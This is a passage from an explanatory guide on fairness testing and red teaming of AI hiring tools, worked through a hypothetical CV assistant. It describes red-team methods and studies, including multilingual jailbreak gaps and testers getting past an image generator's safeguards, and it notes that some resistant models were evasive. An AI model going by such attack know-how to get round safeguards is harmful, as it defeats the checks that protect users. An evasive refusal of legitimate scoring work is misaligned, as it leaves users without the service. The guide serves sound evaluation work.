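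The choice of measure therefore depends on what the team can trust. The difference in true-positive rates measures the harm the firm named in week 1, qualified applicants losing interviews, but only if the recruiters judged fairly. The selection-rate ratio is a safer alarm because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of who is qualified, but a low ratio could reflect either an unfair assistant or an uneven pool of applicants. Calibration matters most where people read a score as a probability. The firm uses the ratio as its alarm and the true-positive rates to help interpret it.

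### The four-fifths guideline

The best-known threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal bodies adopted in 1978. A selection rate for one group that is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection method falls more heavily on that group. The Guidelines also allow smaller differences to count if they are statistically significant, and larger ones not to count if they are based on small numbers.

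Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticise computer scientists for treating the four-fifths guideline as law and building it into popular fairness software. The legal theory of disparate impact also involves questions that no ratio can settle, such as whether the selection method is necessary for the job.

The ratio can also give odd results when selection rates are very high or very low. Selection rates of 90% and 74% give a ratio of 0.82 and pass, although the groups differ by 16 percentage points. Rates of 3% and 2% give 0.67 and fail, although the difference is only one point. The result also depends on whether the test counts selections or rejections. The CV assistant rejects 70% of men and 78% of women, so a ratio of rejection rates would be 0.90 and would pass.

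The guideline's legal standing in the United States is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the federal government on the law, concluded that the disparate-impact rules of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), including the Uniform Guidelines, rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. A Justice Department statement said that the rules had pressured employers to discriminate by race. References to the Guidelines were removed from federal hiring regulations on 31 July, according to the law firm NT Lakis. Another law firm, Ogletree, reported that the EEOC was scheduled to rescind the main part of the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* says the White House is reviewing the proposal.

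The test is still useful, because a customer in Illinois or Germany will want to know whether the assistant turns away qualified women. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) explains that disparate-impact liability will not end with the Guidelines, though a case on its way to the Supreme Court, covered by Law360's *Employment Authority*, could change that. Allen and Timko's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* reports that California, New York, New Jersey and Illinois have recently written this liability into state law, and that some of them formally adopted the Guidelines. Ogletree points out that the calculation is a statistical method, not a legal theory. Experts quoted in Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (2026) advised employers to keep analysing their results.

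A company has to choose in advance both a threshold and what to do when the result is uncertain. In week 3, the recruitment firm's executives agree that a measured ratio below 0.8 requires a repair and one below 0.9 requires an investigation, even if chance could explain the result. A rule that required statistical proof before any repair would let teams avoid repairs by testing too few people.

### What 0.73 proves

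The measured ratio of 0.73 is below four-fifths, but another 800 applicants would have given a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. For ratios, the usual method works with logarithms:

- The natural logarithm of 0.733 is −0.310.
- Its standard error is √(1/44 − 1/200 + 1/180 − 1/600), or about 0.147.
- Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives −0.598 and −0.022.
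- Turning these back into ratios gives 0.55 and 0.98.

The interval excludes 1, so the firm has good evidence that the assistant recommends men and women at different rates. But it includes 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths guideline, so the firm has weak evidence about whether the ratio falls below that threshold. The true ratio could be 0.6, which would be a serious disparity, or 0.9, which would meet the guideline.

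It could have foreseen this in week 3 by calculating how many CVs it needed. Power is the chance that a test will detect a gap that really exists, and 80% is a common target. For selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5% and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For rates of 30% and 22%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1716) ÷ 0.0064, or about 470 people per group. The firm has more than enough men's CVs but fewer than half the women's CVs it needs. Its 800 CVs are about as informative as 300 from each group, so the test had only about a 60% chance of detecting a gap of this size. Adding 270 women's CVs would have helped far more than adding 270 men's.

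Detecting a gap is much easier than showing that it breaches the guideline. If the true ratio is 0.73, the firm would need about 6,100 people per group for an 80% chance that the whole interval falls below 0.8. Few product teams will have that many, which is another reason to start the repair on the basis of the measured ratio.

### From a gap to a repair

In week 13 the specialist and an engineer look for the CVs that account for the gap. They try splitting the results by job, by university and by length of experience before they find a pattern in career breaks of a year or more:

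| | Men recommended | Women recommended |
|---|---|---|
| No career break | 174 of 540 (32%) | 36 of 120 (30%) |
| Career break | 6 of 60 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

The assistant treats men and women with similar careers almost alike. It marks down anyone who has taken a career break, which 40% of the women and 10% of the men have done. Whether this is unfair depends on the job. If a two-year break doesn't help predict how well someone designs bridges, the firm is turning people away for no good reason, and most of the people affected are women.

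Practitioners often try a quick repair that doesn't work. Some participants in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed removed sex from the data. But the CV assistant never received the applicant's sex as a separate fact, and it could still find the career breaks. Another repair, which fairness software often provides, is a lower cut-off score for the group that does worse. This would close the gap immediately, but American law forbids employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex in hiring tests.

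The firm's engineers instead change the assistant's instructions so that it counts total relevant experience and ignores gaps between jobs. They also check that the change does not disadvantage another group, such as older applicants whose experience is less recent. In week 15 they run the same 800 CVs again to see whether the change worked as intended. By then they know those CVs too well for a second good result to prove much, so the week-22 test uses 800 new ones.

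Suppose the assistant now recommends 183 of 600 men and 58 of 200 women. The ratio is 0.95, a large improvement, but its 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 1.22, so the firm still can't rule out a true ratio below 0.8 from the new CVs alone. With about 610 people in each group, the same measured rates would have put the lower end at 0.8. The report should give the interval as well as the 0.95. The customers' real results after the launch can narrow the interval.

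### Systems that write text

Testers can count the hiring assistant's yes-or-no recommendations, but they can't directly measure fairness in the paragraphs it may also write about each applicant for the recruiter. Practitioners in recent studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues had trouble even defining a fair output when a model could write almost anything about almost anyone.

Testers can use paired prompts, which are identical except for a detail that suggests the person's group, usually a name. For example, a tester gives the assistant the same CV under the names "Emily Walsh" and "Greg Walsh" and compares the answers. Any consistent difference must come from the name rather than from differences in qualifications, which can complicate results from real applicants.

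The paired test also needs fewer cases. Suppose the firm runs each of 400 CVs twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The assistant recommends both versions of 102 CVs, neither version of 274, only the man's version of 18 and only the woman's version of 6. The 376 CVs with matching answers don't show which name does better, so the test depends on the other 24. If the name made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur about 2% of the time. The name therefore appears to lower women's recommendation rate by about 3 percentage points, from 30% to 27%. To detect a difference that small with 80% power, the firm would need about 520 CVs run in pairs, or about 3,500 separate CVs in each group.

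Many language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the firm should also run some CVs twice under the same name. If a fifth of the recommendations change between identical runs, it will need more pairs of CVs to distinguish the effect of a name from random variation. It should use many names for each group, because a name can suggest age, class or religion as well as sex, and the model may react to any of them.

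Paired prompts can also make a system look fairer than it is. Changing Greg to Emily doesn't add a career break to the CV, so a paired test could never have found the assistant's biggest problem. A company that runs only paired tests will miss unfairness that comes from differences in people's lives, such as career breaks.

*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta by having them score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs, with the applicants' identities assigned at random. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar experience, education and skills, but gave Black men lower scores than comparable applicants. At a given cut-off, these differences would change an applicant's chance of a job by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

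A test for sex differences alone would have found an advantage for women and missed how the models treated Black men. The experiment also shows why sample size matters. Without pairing, a company needs about 8,100 CVs per group to distinguish a selection rate of 30% from one of 28%, far more than most would collect. All five models are now several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to what a company would find in the model it buys today.

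Scores are numbers, so the firm can compare them directly. To compare paragraphs, it needs a grader, either a person or another language model, to mark each one against a written standard, such as whether it is dismissive of the applicant. Graders make mistakes, which distort the measured gap between groups. Suppose 10% of the paragraphs about women are dismissive and 5% of those about men. A grader who catches 80% of dismissive paragraphs and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 12.5% for women and 8.75% for men. The true rate for women is twice the rate for men, but the measured rate is only about 1.4 times as high.

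A biased grader is worse, because it can create a gap where none exists. If 5% of the paragraphs are dismissive in both groups, but the grader wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones about women and 5% of those about men, the flagged shares will be 13.5% and 8.75%. The assistant would seem to treat women worse, although the gap comes from the grader. This is a particular danger when the same model writes and grades the paragraphs, since it may not flag writing that reflects its own prejudice.

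To guard against both problems, the firm can remove names and pronouns before grading, and have two people independently mark a random sample of perhaps 200 paragraphs from each group. Comparing their marks with the grader's gives its error rates for each group, which the specialist can use to correct the totals. In the example of the unbiased grader, subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate from 12.5% leaves 7.5%. Dividing that by 0.75, the difference between 80% and 5%, gives the true 10%. One expert Jessie Smith interviewed called skilled human review the "gold standard", but said it was slow, expensive and hard to get in large enough samples.

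### From improvisation to procedure

Companies have been slow to adopt anything like these ten steps. In the earliest large study, *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners in 25 product teams at ten major companies, then surveyed 267 more people in the industry. Academic researchers were producing statistical definitions of fairness and algorithms to satisfy them, but had rarely asked what product teams needed. Many practitioners in studies from this period had never tested for fairness. According to the review by Deng and colleagues, some developers found biases "by happenstance" or began to check after "water cooler conversations".

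Studies since 2023 describe more orderly testing. Many fairness specialists had built their own testing pipelines, and one study found that some developers now tested out of habit, especially where their employer supported it. While still defining the problem, teams increasingly considered which groups a system might disadvantage, and user researchers shared what people had told them about stereotyped results. Many practitioners now routinely used free software such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360, which hardly anyone in the early studies had used.

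This change may partly reflect whom the researchers interviewed. A study that recruits fairness specialists will naturally find companies with fairness procedures, and there were far fewer specialists in 2019. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* surveyed product staff, and only 30% reported any fairness testing. A 2024 survey found more practitioners who considered fairness important than Holstein and colleagues had, but the samples differed, and considering fairness important takes much less effort than testing for it. The direction of the change is believable because many separate studies report it, but its size is unknown.

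Software has not removed the need for expertise either. In interviews over several years, people who wanted to use fairness software often did not know the difference between disparate impact and equal opportunity. Toolkits usually measure disparate impact with the selection-rate ratio, while equal opportunity compares true-positive rates. In the example of the 800 CVs, one of these measures would have indicated a problem and the other would have shown a gap of zero. Someone who doesn't understand the difference can choose the more reassuring result without intending to deceive anyone.

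Large companies have the same troubles with systems that the standard measures were not designed for. In 2022, Yan and colleagues interviewed 11 engineers and researchers who built recommender systems, which choose the videos, products or posts that people see. Their paper, published in 2025, covers seven companies, each with over a billion customers a year. The engineers struggled to find time for fairness and lacked a shared vocabulary with their legal and data colleagues. They also had to be fair to two sides at once. For example, showing more videos by little-known creators helps those creators, but viewers may get videos they don't want. Later recommendations are based on what people watch now, so a small disadvantage can grow.

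### Convenient measures

*Pragmatic Fairness* (Smith, Madaio and colleagues, 2025) is the published version of the study in Jessie Smith's dissertation. It draws on the same experts from industry and universities, who described how tests change under pressure from product teams' schedules, a lack of data or authority, and the need to win over senior managers. The researchers call the result "pragmatic fairness", meaning a test that is good enough under the circumstances but not ideal.

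Two experts who lacked group data had turned to statistics for the system as a whole, such as the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when every musician on a service gets equal exposure and approaches 1 when a single musician gets it all. If ten musicians share all the plays equally and another ten get none, the coefficient is 0.5, whether or not the ten who get none are all women. A company can therefore use it to detect concentrated exposure, but not to tell whether a particular group is losing out.

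Another expert's team used test accounts to imitate people it could not reach, such as a nurse in Bangladesh, and checked what the system recommended. This method can spot gross failures with few resources, but it relies on employees' ideas of what a nurse in Bangladesh would do. The expert accepted that it was no substitute for recruiting one.

Convenience also affects which groups get tested. One expert's team had a list of 12 to 15 characteristics, such as sex and disability, that it would check for every feature if it had unlimited time, but it chose those that offered the most benefit for the money. Another expert described comparing large and small music producers because managers cared about the market. These commercial categories may overlap with social ones, as when poorer musicians make lower-quality recordings, but a team won't know unless it checks. *Assessing the Fairness of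 AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2021) had already found that business priorities often drove such decisions.

Several experts chose simple measures because executives would understand and support them. This is defensible, since a selection-rate ratio that a vice president understands may lead to a repair, while a better measure that executives reject will not. But a simple measure can improve without anyone being better off. One expert's remedy was to write down in ordinary English what a rise or fall in the number would mean for an affected person, and then to look for ways to change the number without achieving the goal. For example, the recruitment firm could raise its selection-rate ratio to 1 by recommending unqualified women at random. The true-positive rates would stay equal, but the false-positive rate for women would rise from 10% to about 21%, which is a good reason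 to report that rate too.

### Gaps that teams find and leave

Even after testers measure a gap, the company weighs fixing it against its other priorities. Fairness testers usually don't own the model, so they depend on the product team to repair it. One expert had heard product teams say they had no capacity this quarter and ask the testers to come back in three to six months, and thought this quite reasonable. It may be reasonable for a music service, but six months is a long time to wait when a hiring tool is turning away qualified applicants every day.

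Three of the experts described a less visible way that gaps can persist. Their companies set no fairness threshold. Teams made the system as fair as they could without reducing its ordinary performance by more than a fixed amount. Suppose the recruitment firm worked this way and let its engineers reduce the assistant's accuracy by at most 1%. One repair raises the ratio from 0.73 to 0.79 and lowers accuracy by 0.2%. Another raises the ratio to 0.95 but lowers accuracy by 1.5%. The engineers would have to choose the first, which leaves the assistant below four-fifths, and anyone reading the record would see that they had done everything the rules allowed.

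Jessie Smith defends such compromises as better than doing nothing, while accepting that they can leave people exposed to harm. That is a fair defence of an employee with little power, but a much weaker one of the executives who set the limit, because they could have set a minimum for fairness and accepted lower accuracy. A loss of accuracy may also be a poor reason to refuse a repair. If the firm measures accuracy against the decisions of recruiters who marked applicants down for career breaks, an assistant that stops doing so will seem less accurate because it has improved.

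Two experts suggested letting a panel of randomly selected citizens choose a fairness measure or threshold after hearing from specialists and discussing the options. OpenAI and Meta have funded panels of this kind on other questions. A panel would bring in people who don't answer to the product team, but the company usually decides what the panel may discuss, and can leave out whether the product should exist.

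The recruitment firm is too small for a citizens' panel, but it can ask a few past applicants, including some with career breaks, to comment on the threshold in week 3. It can also reverse the usual order of limits, so that engineers first bring every ratio to at least 0.8 and then recover as much accuracy as they can. If no repair achieves this by week 15, the specialist sends the executives the ratio, its interval, the repairs the engineers tried and what each would have cost. The executives then have nine weeks, rather than two days, to decide whether to launch an assistant that still recommends too few women.

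## Organising a red team and reading its results

The fairness test measures a harm that the recruitment firm named in week 1. The red team, which starts in week 16 when the assistant is nearly complete, also looks for failures that nobody has listed. It has only six weeks, so its findings will depend heavily on what the firm decides before the first attack.

Red teaming seems to be more common among people who build AI features than among product staff in general, of whom 14% reported it. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people on Microsoft product teams and then surveyed the company's developers. In the survey, 48% had tried red teaming for responsible AI. People interested in the subject may be overrepresented, because only 332 of the 12,878 people emailed responded, and only 182 of those responses covered language models. Microsoft also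 requires a review before any AI feature is released, which most companies don't. One interviewee recalled that red teaming at Microsoft "used to be very random", with staff typing in a few prompts to see what caused offence. By the time of the study, a central team tested for security faults and smaller teams with inside knowledge tested particular products.

### Start with the harm

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) give a detailed account of more than 80 operations that Microsoft's red team, formed in 2018, had carried out by October 2024. They advise starting with possible real-world harm and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it. Testers who start with a favourite attack are more likely to find faults that don't matter in practice.

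For each attack, the team records the system tested, the kind of person the team is imitating, the methods, the weakness and the impact. That person may be an ordinary user with no hostile intent. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker works to produce it, yet most safety research assumes an attacker.

The system under test includes everything around the model. In one operation, the testers found a serious security fault in a video-processing product, caused by an outdated piece of ordinary software. The engineers updated the software and isolated it from the network. In another operation, the testers checked an image generator for gender stereotypes by submitting each description 50 times without mentioning anyone's sex, then labelling the pictures by hand. The team also found that simple methods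 often worked as well as mathematically advanced ones, which is encouraging for a firm with no research staff.

The recruitment firm's plan might look like this:

| Harm | Who might cause it | Who tests for it | Testers' hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unqualified applicant gets a high score | An applicant who tampers with a CV | Two contracted security testers | 120 |
| One customer sees another customer's applicants | A dishonest recruiter, or an honest one by accident | The same two testers | 80 |
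| The assistant describes an applicant in demeaning terms | Nobody on purpose | 20 past applicants and recruiters, for two hours each | 40 |
| The assistant misreads unusual CVs | Nobody on purpose | One engineer with an automated attacker | 40 |

The firm has set aside 280 hours for testing and 60 working days for two engineers to support the red team. The engineers will spend most of those days setting up accounts, reproducing failures and starting repairs.

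### Choosing the testers

| Testers | What speaks for them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Own staff | They know the product, can start early and can see confidential material | They share the builders' assumptions |
| Contracted experts | They bring scarce skills and some independence | They are expensive and need time to learn the product |
| Members of the public | They are numerous and cheap, and some have ideas the company lacks | Quality varies, and few can judge technical answers |
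| People the harm would affect | They recognise subtle harm that others miss | The work can distress them |
| Automated attackers | They make thousands of attempts and can repeat them exactly | They search mainly for harms that somebody has listed |

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented early use of the public as red teamers. Anthropic had 324 American crowdworkers make 38,961 attacks on chat assistants of several types and sizes. In each attack, a worker held a short conversation, chose the more harmful of two answers at every turn, and then scored the attack's success from 0 to 4. Most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations. At those rates, pay for all the attacks would have totalled about $58,000 to $74,000.

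Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types showed no such trend. The most resistant assistants used a filter that picked the least harmful of 16 possible answers, but they often resisted attacks by being evasive. A company should therefore measure usefulness alongside safety, since a CV-scoring assistant that refused to score anyone would withstand most attacks despite being useless.

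The attacks were also less varied than their number suggests. About 50 people made roughly 80% of them, and because workers were paid per task, some filled in the same template repeatedly. Nobody tried to get the models to write harmful code, although the models had been trained on code. Anthropic's staff, testing informally, found a class of successful attacks that did not appear in the crowd's collection. The models are now obsolete, but a company that hires a crowd today could easily make the same mistakes with pay and instructions.

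Ganguli and colleagues also couldn't always tell whether a dangerous-looking answer about weapons or drugs was correct. Microsoft's team had the same problem and brought in specialists to judge answers on medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. Outside testers can also notice things that no specification mentions. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), red teaming revealed that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked.

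People who face a particular prejudice can be very efficient at finding it. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 South Koreans who had studied at universities outside Seoul. Employers, and even dates, often look down on graduates of these universities. In 45-minute sessions, the participants made 82 attempts to get chatbots to express this prejudice and judged 52 of them successful. Many drew on their own experiences. One private tutor used what he had heard about parents who hire only graduates of prestigious universities. The participants' fees came to $760, though the researchers' time and the psychological safeguards would have cost much more. The participants graded their own attempts, so the success rate is less informative than the examples they found.

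### People and automated attackers

Several recent studies report that automated attackers find more faults than people do, faster and at lower cost. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) accepts this result but points out that the comparisons use a fixed list of harms. Software can search such a list thoroughly without detecting that a harm is missing from it.

Gaikwad put 75 harmful requests to a small open model in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English but 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Software did the translating and the grading, so the percentage is rough, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. Microsoft's team found that one of its own models' safety training in English carried over "surprisingly well" to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The recruitment firm can't assume either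 result holds for the model it buys, so if its customers receive CVs in Tagalog, it needs a tester who reads Tagalog.

Red teams can usually combine people and software instead of choosing between them. *Beyond Automation* (2026) compared security testers who had help from a language model with testers who did not. The aided testers found an average of 9.4 high-severity or critical faults each, against 4.1 for the unaided testers. As a group, the aided testers also found 58 faults that the unaided group missed, but they missed 16 that the unaided group found, 11 of which were high-severity or critical.

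The help also created more work for whoever sorted the findings. Judging by the published shares, aided testers each reported about six of the less serious faults, roughly four times as many as unaided testers. The testers were trying to break into computer systems, where it is fairly clear whether an attack has worked. The help may be less of an advantage in testing for demeaning language, which software is worse at recognising.

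*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) also favours combining manual and automated testing, because manual testing is slow, expensive and inconsistent. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) proposes separating the tasks that software does alone, those that people do with its help and those that people do alone. At the recruitment firm, software could produce thousands of oddly formatted CVs, and a recruiter could decide which of the resulting mistakes would stop someone from getting an interview.

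### Access, hours and instructions

Ahmad and colleagues describe what testers can learn by attacking a system at different stages. Testing an early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but the findings may be out of date by launch. Testing a nearly finished version shows whether the safeguards work. Only the released product has every protection in place, including user monitoring, but by then people are already exposed to its faults.

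The recruitment firm cannot get a version of its supplier's model without safeguards. It can give the testers the finished assistant, with a recruiter account and an applicant account, and let the supporting engineers read the system's logs. It also needs the supplier's written permission, because a red team's traffic looks like misuse and the supplier might block the account. Getting permission can take time. A large 2026 study of red teaming left out several companies' closed models because the companies did not reply to requests for permission to attack them.

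*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks, and the instructions ranged from a single sentence to several hundred words. To see how much the wording mattered, the researchers took the instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm, at three levels of detail. An automated attacker then used the 45 versions against five models, making 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results.

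| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |

The kind of harm named in the instructions affected the odds of success almost as much as which model was attacked. More detail about the harm reduced success for physical harm and loss of personal autonomy, but for psychological harm the most detailed instructions worked best. The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker, because their presence depended on which of the five original texts was used, and those texts differed in many other ways. The attackers were software, and people may respond differently to the same instructions.

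Giving every tester the same instructions would still be unwise. The recruitment firm could ask half of its past applicants to look for anything that would upset or disadvantage them, and the other half to look for demeaning descriptions of career breaks. It should also plan more than one session for each person. Kim and colleagues' participants struggled until their first success and then improved quickly, and 14 of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short.

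### From an attempt to a repair

A useful record lets somebody else repeat the attack. OpenAI asks its outside testers for the exact input and output, the type of harm, a risk level and the reasons for it. The recruitment firm should add the assistant's version and the number of tries, since the same input can fail nine times and succeed on the tenth.

Grades for red team attacks can be unreliable because people often disagree about how well an attack worked. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rescore 1,000 of the attacks. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement among the reviewers and the original attackers was only 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the question was reduced to a yes or no on whether the attack had succeeded.

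Two people should grade each finding separately, using written definitions. At the recruitment firm, a grade of "high" could mean that an applicant wrongly loses an interview or that somebody sees data they shouldn't. The specialist would settle disagreements. Definitions of harm may make attackers less successful, so she can give the definitions only to the graders.

Microsoft's red team only finds faults, and the product teams have the staff to repair them. The testers have one less reason to play a fault down because they won't have to fix it, but a finding can sit in a product team's queue. The recruitment firm's testers should therefore send every high-severity finding to the lead engineer and the auditor the day they find it. If they save everything for a report in week 21, the engineers will have only two weeks for all the repairs.

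Testers need to retry an attack several times after a fix, because it may fail by chance. Suppose a tester raises an unqualified applicant's score in 4 of 20 tries, and the engineers add a check to prevent it. If the check did nothing, the attack would still fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time, because 0.8<sup>10</sup> is 0.107. It would fail fourteen times in a row about 4% of the time. The tester should then vary the attack, since a check that stops only one exact wording does little to fix the problem, and make sure that honest CVs still get sensible scores.

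Repairs can create new faults, so Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through several rounds of attack and repair. Old faults can also return when the model changes, so product teams at Microsoft must repeat their red teaming whenever they switch models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the company both repeated attacks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers, alongside internal and external testing. The recruitment firm can do a small version of this by adding the red team's successful attacks to its weekly run of 200 test CVs.

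### No failures in 300 attempts

Suppose the testers make 300 attempts to get an unqualified applicant a high score and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. The largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

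(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> = 0.0099, or about 1%

Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation, which is 6% for 50 attempts. Gaikwad's figure for no failures in 50 English requests is 7.1% because he used a slightly stricter interval.

Even taken at face value, a 1% failure rate would mean 200 wrong scores among 20,000 such CVs. The attempts are also probably not independent. If the testers had ten ideas and tried 30 small variations of each, they may have learned little more than from ten attempts, for which the upper limit is 26%.

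More importantly, the calculation applies only to future attempts that resemble the test. A dishonest applicant drops what fails, builds on what nearly works, and stops when he succeeds, so his attempts are not random. Someone who has learned where a fault is can exploit it every time, even if it shows up in only one random attempt in a million, and if he posts the method online, other applicants can copy it.

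Even if all of a red team's attacks fail, an attacker can succeed just by trying more times, without learning anything from earlier attempts. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the testers have a 22% chance of seeing no successes in 300 attempts. An attacker who uses a script to make 1,000 attempts has a 99% chance of at least one success.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a red team's failure to find risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when its access or resources were limited. The firm's executives will learn more if they are told how much effort the team made, for example that two experienced testers with recruiter accounts spent 120 hours on the problem and failed. That gives them some idea of the resources an attack would take. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly describe the aim of security work as making a successful attack take more resources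 than it is worth to the attacker.

### Five teams with the same habits

A company worried about missing a flaw can hire more teams. If each of five independent teams has a 0.3 chance of finding it, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − 0.3)<sup>5</sup> = 1 − 0.168 = 0.832, or about 83%

This assumes that when one team misses a flaw, the next team is no more likely to miss it. But teams with the same training, tools and instructions tend to look in the same places. Suppose every team looks for the same half of all flaws and independently finds 60% of them, while no team looks for the other half. Each team still finds 30% of flaws overall, but five teams together find only 0.5 × (1 − 0.4<sup>5</sup>), or 49%, and adding more such teams could not raise the total above 50%.

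Now suppose that three teams look for one kind of flaw and two look for the other, and each team still finds 60% of the flaws it looks for. Together they would find 89% of all the flaws, at the same total cost. A company choosing its fifth team should therefore consider which kinds of flaw the first four would never look for.

Automated attackers can become less varied too. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) followed an attacker that learned from its results. By the twelfth round of training, its attacks succeeded more often than at the start, but the variety among attacks aimed at the same harm had fallen by 37% to 39%. The exact percentages mean little because there were only three runs and the stopping point depended on the loss of variety. Adjusting for attack length also made the drop smaller. Still, anyone who tracked only the success rate could easily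 have missed the loss of variety.

Repeating a test helps find flaws that an attacker misses by chance. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of 400 runs, the most reliable AI attacker broke in fully on 85% of its runs. At that rate, the chance of at least one full break-in across two independent runs would be about 98%. But it strongly favoured one route, so even with many runs it might miss attacks that combine weaknesses in several services.

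### Is red teaming mostly for show?

Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined recent industry exercises and the research literature and found little agreement on what red teaming means, what it should cover or what should count as success. They accept that red teaming can be valuable, but say that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk comes close to "security theater", a display of safety that doesn't protect anyone.

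Later work by Feffer and colleagues makes the criticism more serious. A manager who wants a clean result can get one without telling anybody to lie, by keeping the exercise short, hiring testers who think like the builders, and choosing instructions that lead them away from the worst harms. The company can then truthfully say that a red team attacked the product and found little. Some published reports in the review mentioned red teaming without describing the instructions, so readers could not tell whether the exercise had been limited in this way.

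Practitioners can reply that red teaming finds real faults and that companies fix them, as Microsoft did with its video product. OpenAI also strengthened its image generator's safeguards before release, after testers got around the ones meant to block sexual content. These examples show that red teaming can be more than a public display, but not how often it is, because neither company says how many serious findings it left unfixed.

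Another reply to critics is that red teaming was never meant to measure how often failures happen. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before automated measurement. On this view, the red team discovers that a kind of failure is possible, and a separate test with a fixed set of cases measures its frequency. Microsoft's red team makes the same distinction between its work and safety benchmarks, which it leaves to other teams.

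This is a good answer for a company that uses red teaming that way, but it doesn't justify advertising a low attack success rate as proof of safety. It also makes the lack of a common definition less worrying, because two companies can reasonably run very different exercises if each says what it did. Feffer and Sinha list questions for planning and documenting an exercise, and Feffer and colleagues suggest that companies which can't publish their instructions should at least describe them. The recruitment firm could do this on one page, listing the harms, the testers' backgrounds, their access and hours, the gist of their instructions, and what nobody tested.

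### Looking after the testers

Red teamers may spend hours trying to get a model to describe violence, abuse or hatred. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that this can be harder on them than on content moderators, who review material that others have made. A red teamer has to think like an abuser or a racist and help to produce the material. Testers in earlier research reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, and some felt worse about themselves as they got better at the job.

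The evidence on how common such distress is is limited and mixed. Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers mostly enjoyed the work and reported few negative feelings, but they chose their own topics and could leave at any time. Kim and colleagues measured their 20 participants before and after the 45-minute task, without a comparison group. Distress rose sharply, and participants felt that others thought less of their group, although their individual self-esteem held steady. Five participants had reactions that worried the researchers, such as shame, a pounding heart or a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Nobody later reported lasting distress, and many participants also found the work empowering because they were protecting people like themselves.

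In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who label content, moderate it or red-team AI systems for a living, and interviewed 22. Participants described failures of workplace support and poor career prospects, but only nine of the people surveyed did any red teaming. Content moderators have been studied far more than red teamers, and much of the advice for red teamers therefore comes from other occupations.

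Employers and researchers already use several protections. Kim and colleagues warned applicants about the content, screened them for signs of trauma and excluded seven. Participants could stop at any time with full pay, and one ended the task ten minutes early. Everyone had a break with an optional breathing exercise, then a debriefing and the offer of free counselling. Anthropic gave its reviewers a preview of each harmful conversation so that they could skip it, set up a group chat for them with one another and the researchers, and surveyed their well-being. Bullwinkel and colleagues also stress that red teams need mental health resources and procedures that let testers step away.

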